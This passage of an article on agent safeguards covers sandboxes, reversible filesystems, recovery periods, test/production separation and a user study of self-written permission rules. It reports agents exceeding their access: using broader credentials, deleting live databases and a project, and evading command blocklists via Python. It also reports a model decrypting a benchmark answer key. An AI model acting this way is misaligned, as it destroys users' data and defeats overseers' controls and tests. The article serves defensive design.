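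Narrow credentials don't limit an agent that can find broader ones, as one did at PocketOS. A sandbox that lets commands read most of the computer wouldn't have hidden the broader token. Claude Code users can block access to particular folders, but they have to know where their credentials are.

The main drawback of setting limits in advance is the work of finding out what each task needs and what each token permits. PocketOS was wrong about what a token permitted. According to Rashidi, none of the enforcement systems in the survey deals with mistakes by the people who write the limits.

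### Snapshots and undo

Anthropic warns that the copies Claude Code saves before editing files don't cover changes made by shell commands. Git can undo some of those changes, but it doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which often contain passwords, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes building undo into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Its prototype, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

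YoloFS also controls access to files. If a malicious component tries to read the user's private key while an agent is building a program, YoloFS pauses the read and prompts the user to allow or refuse access to the key file. The user can refuse permanently, which blocks every command that tries to open the file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. A program answered the permission prompts according to a fixed policy. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked about it in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but the original files were still intact.

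The outcome of those 3 tasks would depend on the user's final review, but no real users took part. Someone who skims permission prompts might skim a list of changed files too. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 interruptions per task and Claude Code alone averaged 0.9, with success rates of 99% and 98%. Codex with its sandbox also averaged 0.4 interruptions, but YoloFS specified a file in its questions and its changes were reversible.

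None of this would bring back last year's orders, which are on the hosting provider's computers. Only the provider can make that deletion reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour recovery period. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had relied on Railway running their requests without further checks. A confirmation prompt would leave those scripts waiting for an answer, while a recovery period lets them continue.

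Replit introduced a seven-day recovery period for deleted databases in October 2025, although users initially had to ask support staff to restore them. A recovery period has to be long enough for somebody to notice the loss. If a company's accountants open last year's orders once a month, the seven days could end before they find out the orders are gone.

### Why undo fails for messages, payments and leaks

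Undo returns a system to an earlier state, but it can't remove copies or reverse effects outside that system. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the sender can ask the recipient to delete it but can't force them to. A payment can be reversed only if the recipient or a bank cooperates, and a fraudster may already have moved the money.

Leaked data is worse because the owner may not know who has it. Changing a leaked password stops further use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, and a leaked medical history can't be replaced.

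Restoring deleted data can also come too late, as it did for the people collecting rental cars after the PocketOS deletion.

For these actions, the limit has to apply before the agent acts. An email agent could have permission to write drafts but not to send them, and a shopping agent could use a card with a low spending limit. The software could also hold each email for two minutes before sending it, but this helps only if the user notices the mistake in that time and cancels the email.

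### Fixed prohibitions

A fixed prohibition blocks an action even if the agent has a plausible reason for it. If the hosting provider refused all database deletions by agents, last year's orders would be safe, but the developer would have to delete the test copy by hand. Doing that twice a year is a minor inconvenience, but people are likely to lift a ban that gets in the way every day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

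Lists of forbidden commands are weak because there are many ways to do the same thing. An agent that can't use `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, can delete it with one line of Python. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that most could be bypassed. A rule that protects the file or database itself is much stronger, since it applies whatever command the agent uses.

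Rules can also stop applying when users change another setting. In the Claude Code mode that automatically approves sandboxed commands, rules that forbid a command still work, but according to Anthropic, rules that require a prompt apply only to commands that can't run in the sandbox. A developer who turns on this mode may expect a prompt that never appears.

### Separate test and production systems

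Separating test data from live data can make a vague instruction safe by removing the wrong choices. If the agent's environment contains only the test copy, "the old database" can only mean that copy. Even if the agent misunderstands something else, it can't reach last year's orders. Replit introduced this separation after its agent deleted Lemkin's live data.

The credentials have to be separate too, or the agent can cross from one system to the other, as it did at PocketOS.

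A company has to pay for the second system, keep it similar to the first, and fill it with realistic data that doesn't expose its customers. Some faults appear only on the live system, and tested changes eventually have to be made there. Read-only access lets an agent investigate a live database without changing it, and Anthropic says such an agent can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write. The agent could still leak what it reads, so it still needs the network limits.

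Companies have little evidence to help them choose among these protections. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark, so it isn't clear which would prevent more damage for the same effort.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Outside software companies, users will often set the limits themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without software backgrounds could protect themselves this way. The 113 participants, US residents recruited online in August 2026, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping.

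The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
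- buying an airport lounge pass for $25
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review: a model let 8 actions run and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The model never blocked anything itself, so this wasn't a test of a system like auto mode.

Before the day began, the third group chose a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

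| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by seeing fewer prompts was also too small and variable to be statistically reliable. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

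The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. They chose "never" for only 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatically" rules allowed 15. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

Those approvals account for the whole shortfall. If this group had approved 40% of its overreach prompts, as the people who approved each action did, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than those people blocked.

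It isn't clear why people approved so many of the actions sent back to them. The number of prompts can't be the main reason, because the automated-review group saw almost as many and approved far fewer. It also doesn't seem to be only that the most cautious people chose "never" and left less cautious people to answer the prompts. For spending, 31 of 35 people chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 35% of the group asked to approve each action.

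Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so this is a guess. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the least.

#### Limits on the causal claims

The experiment compared three complete designs that differed in when people made decisions, how many prompts they saw and whether they wrote rules, so the result can't be attributed to rule-writing alone. The comparison of approval rates is even weaker because people in the third group saw only the overreach that their own rules sent to them for approval.

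Assignment wasn't fully random either. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was 25.0 points, so the late recruits don't explain it. But only 16 people in that comparison wrote rules, so the estimate is rough.

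The session lasted about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. People might write firmer rules for their own bank account, or after a bad experience. They might also use "never" more often if the categories were narrower.

#### Why people avoided firm rules

"Ask" is a reasonable choice when categories are broad. A ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but it would also have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. Across all the categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

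That doesn't fully explain the preference for "ask". Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing else. People couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. Some also changed their minds later. People who had answered "never" to an example before the simulation faced a matching overreach prompt 56 times and approved it 24 times.

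Yan suggests showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce and proposing narrower rules based on their answers. For instance, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those messages while still confirming messages to strangers. The study didn't test these ideas.

A real product would also need a way to decide which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and tested it separately. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The experiment itself used fixed categories, so these errors didn't affect its results.

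### What organisations can add

Administrators can take some choices away from individual users. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example configuration for Claude Code that blocks access to files containing secrets, turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. Under this configuration, a developer couldn't add a rule allowing every Python command.

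These settings don't apply to every session. A policy file on a laptop has no effect on sessions in Anthropic's cloud, and Cowork doesn't fetch the Claude Code policies that administrators set in Anthropic's online console. If a company distributes policies in two ways, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranked source and ignores most of the other without a warning. Administrators can check whether a setting works by trying a forbidden action in each product. No one has tested whether locked settings reduce damage across a company.

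*Habituation at the Gate* proposes three measures for people who review agents' code: rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. The study didn't test any of them. Rotation could bring in reviewers who know the code less well. It may also do little if reviewers become less careful with agents' code in general, because they would take that habit to the next project.

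Auditing long runs of approvals makes more sense for code review than for permission prompts. If each decision is independent, a reviewer who approves 42% of agents' code would approve ten changes in a row only about once in 5,300 tries. A user who approves 97% of permission prompts has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, even if they read every one. An audit of prompts would therefore flag many careful users. Planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command would test attention better.

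Organisations should also check old permissions after a model update. Anthropic warns that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In one case, a Claude model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Access to a folder or token that was harmless with an older model may be more dangerous with a newer one.

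No published test measures how well such checks work, but a company could run one cheaply. It could leave a fake administrator token in a test project, give the old and new models the same task under the same permissions, and block the login they need to finish it. If only the new model tries to use the token, the company should tighten the permissions before switching.
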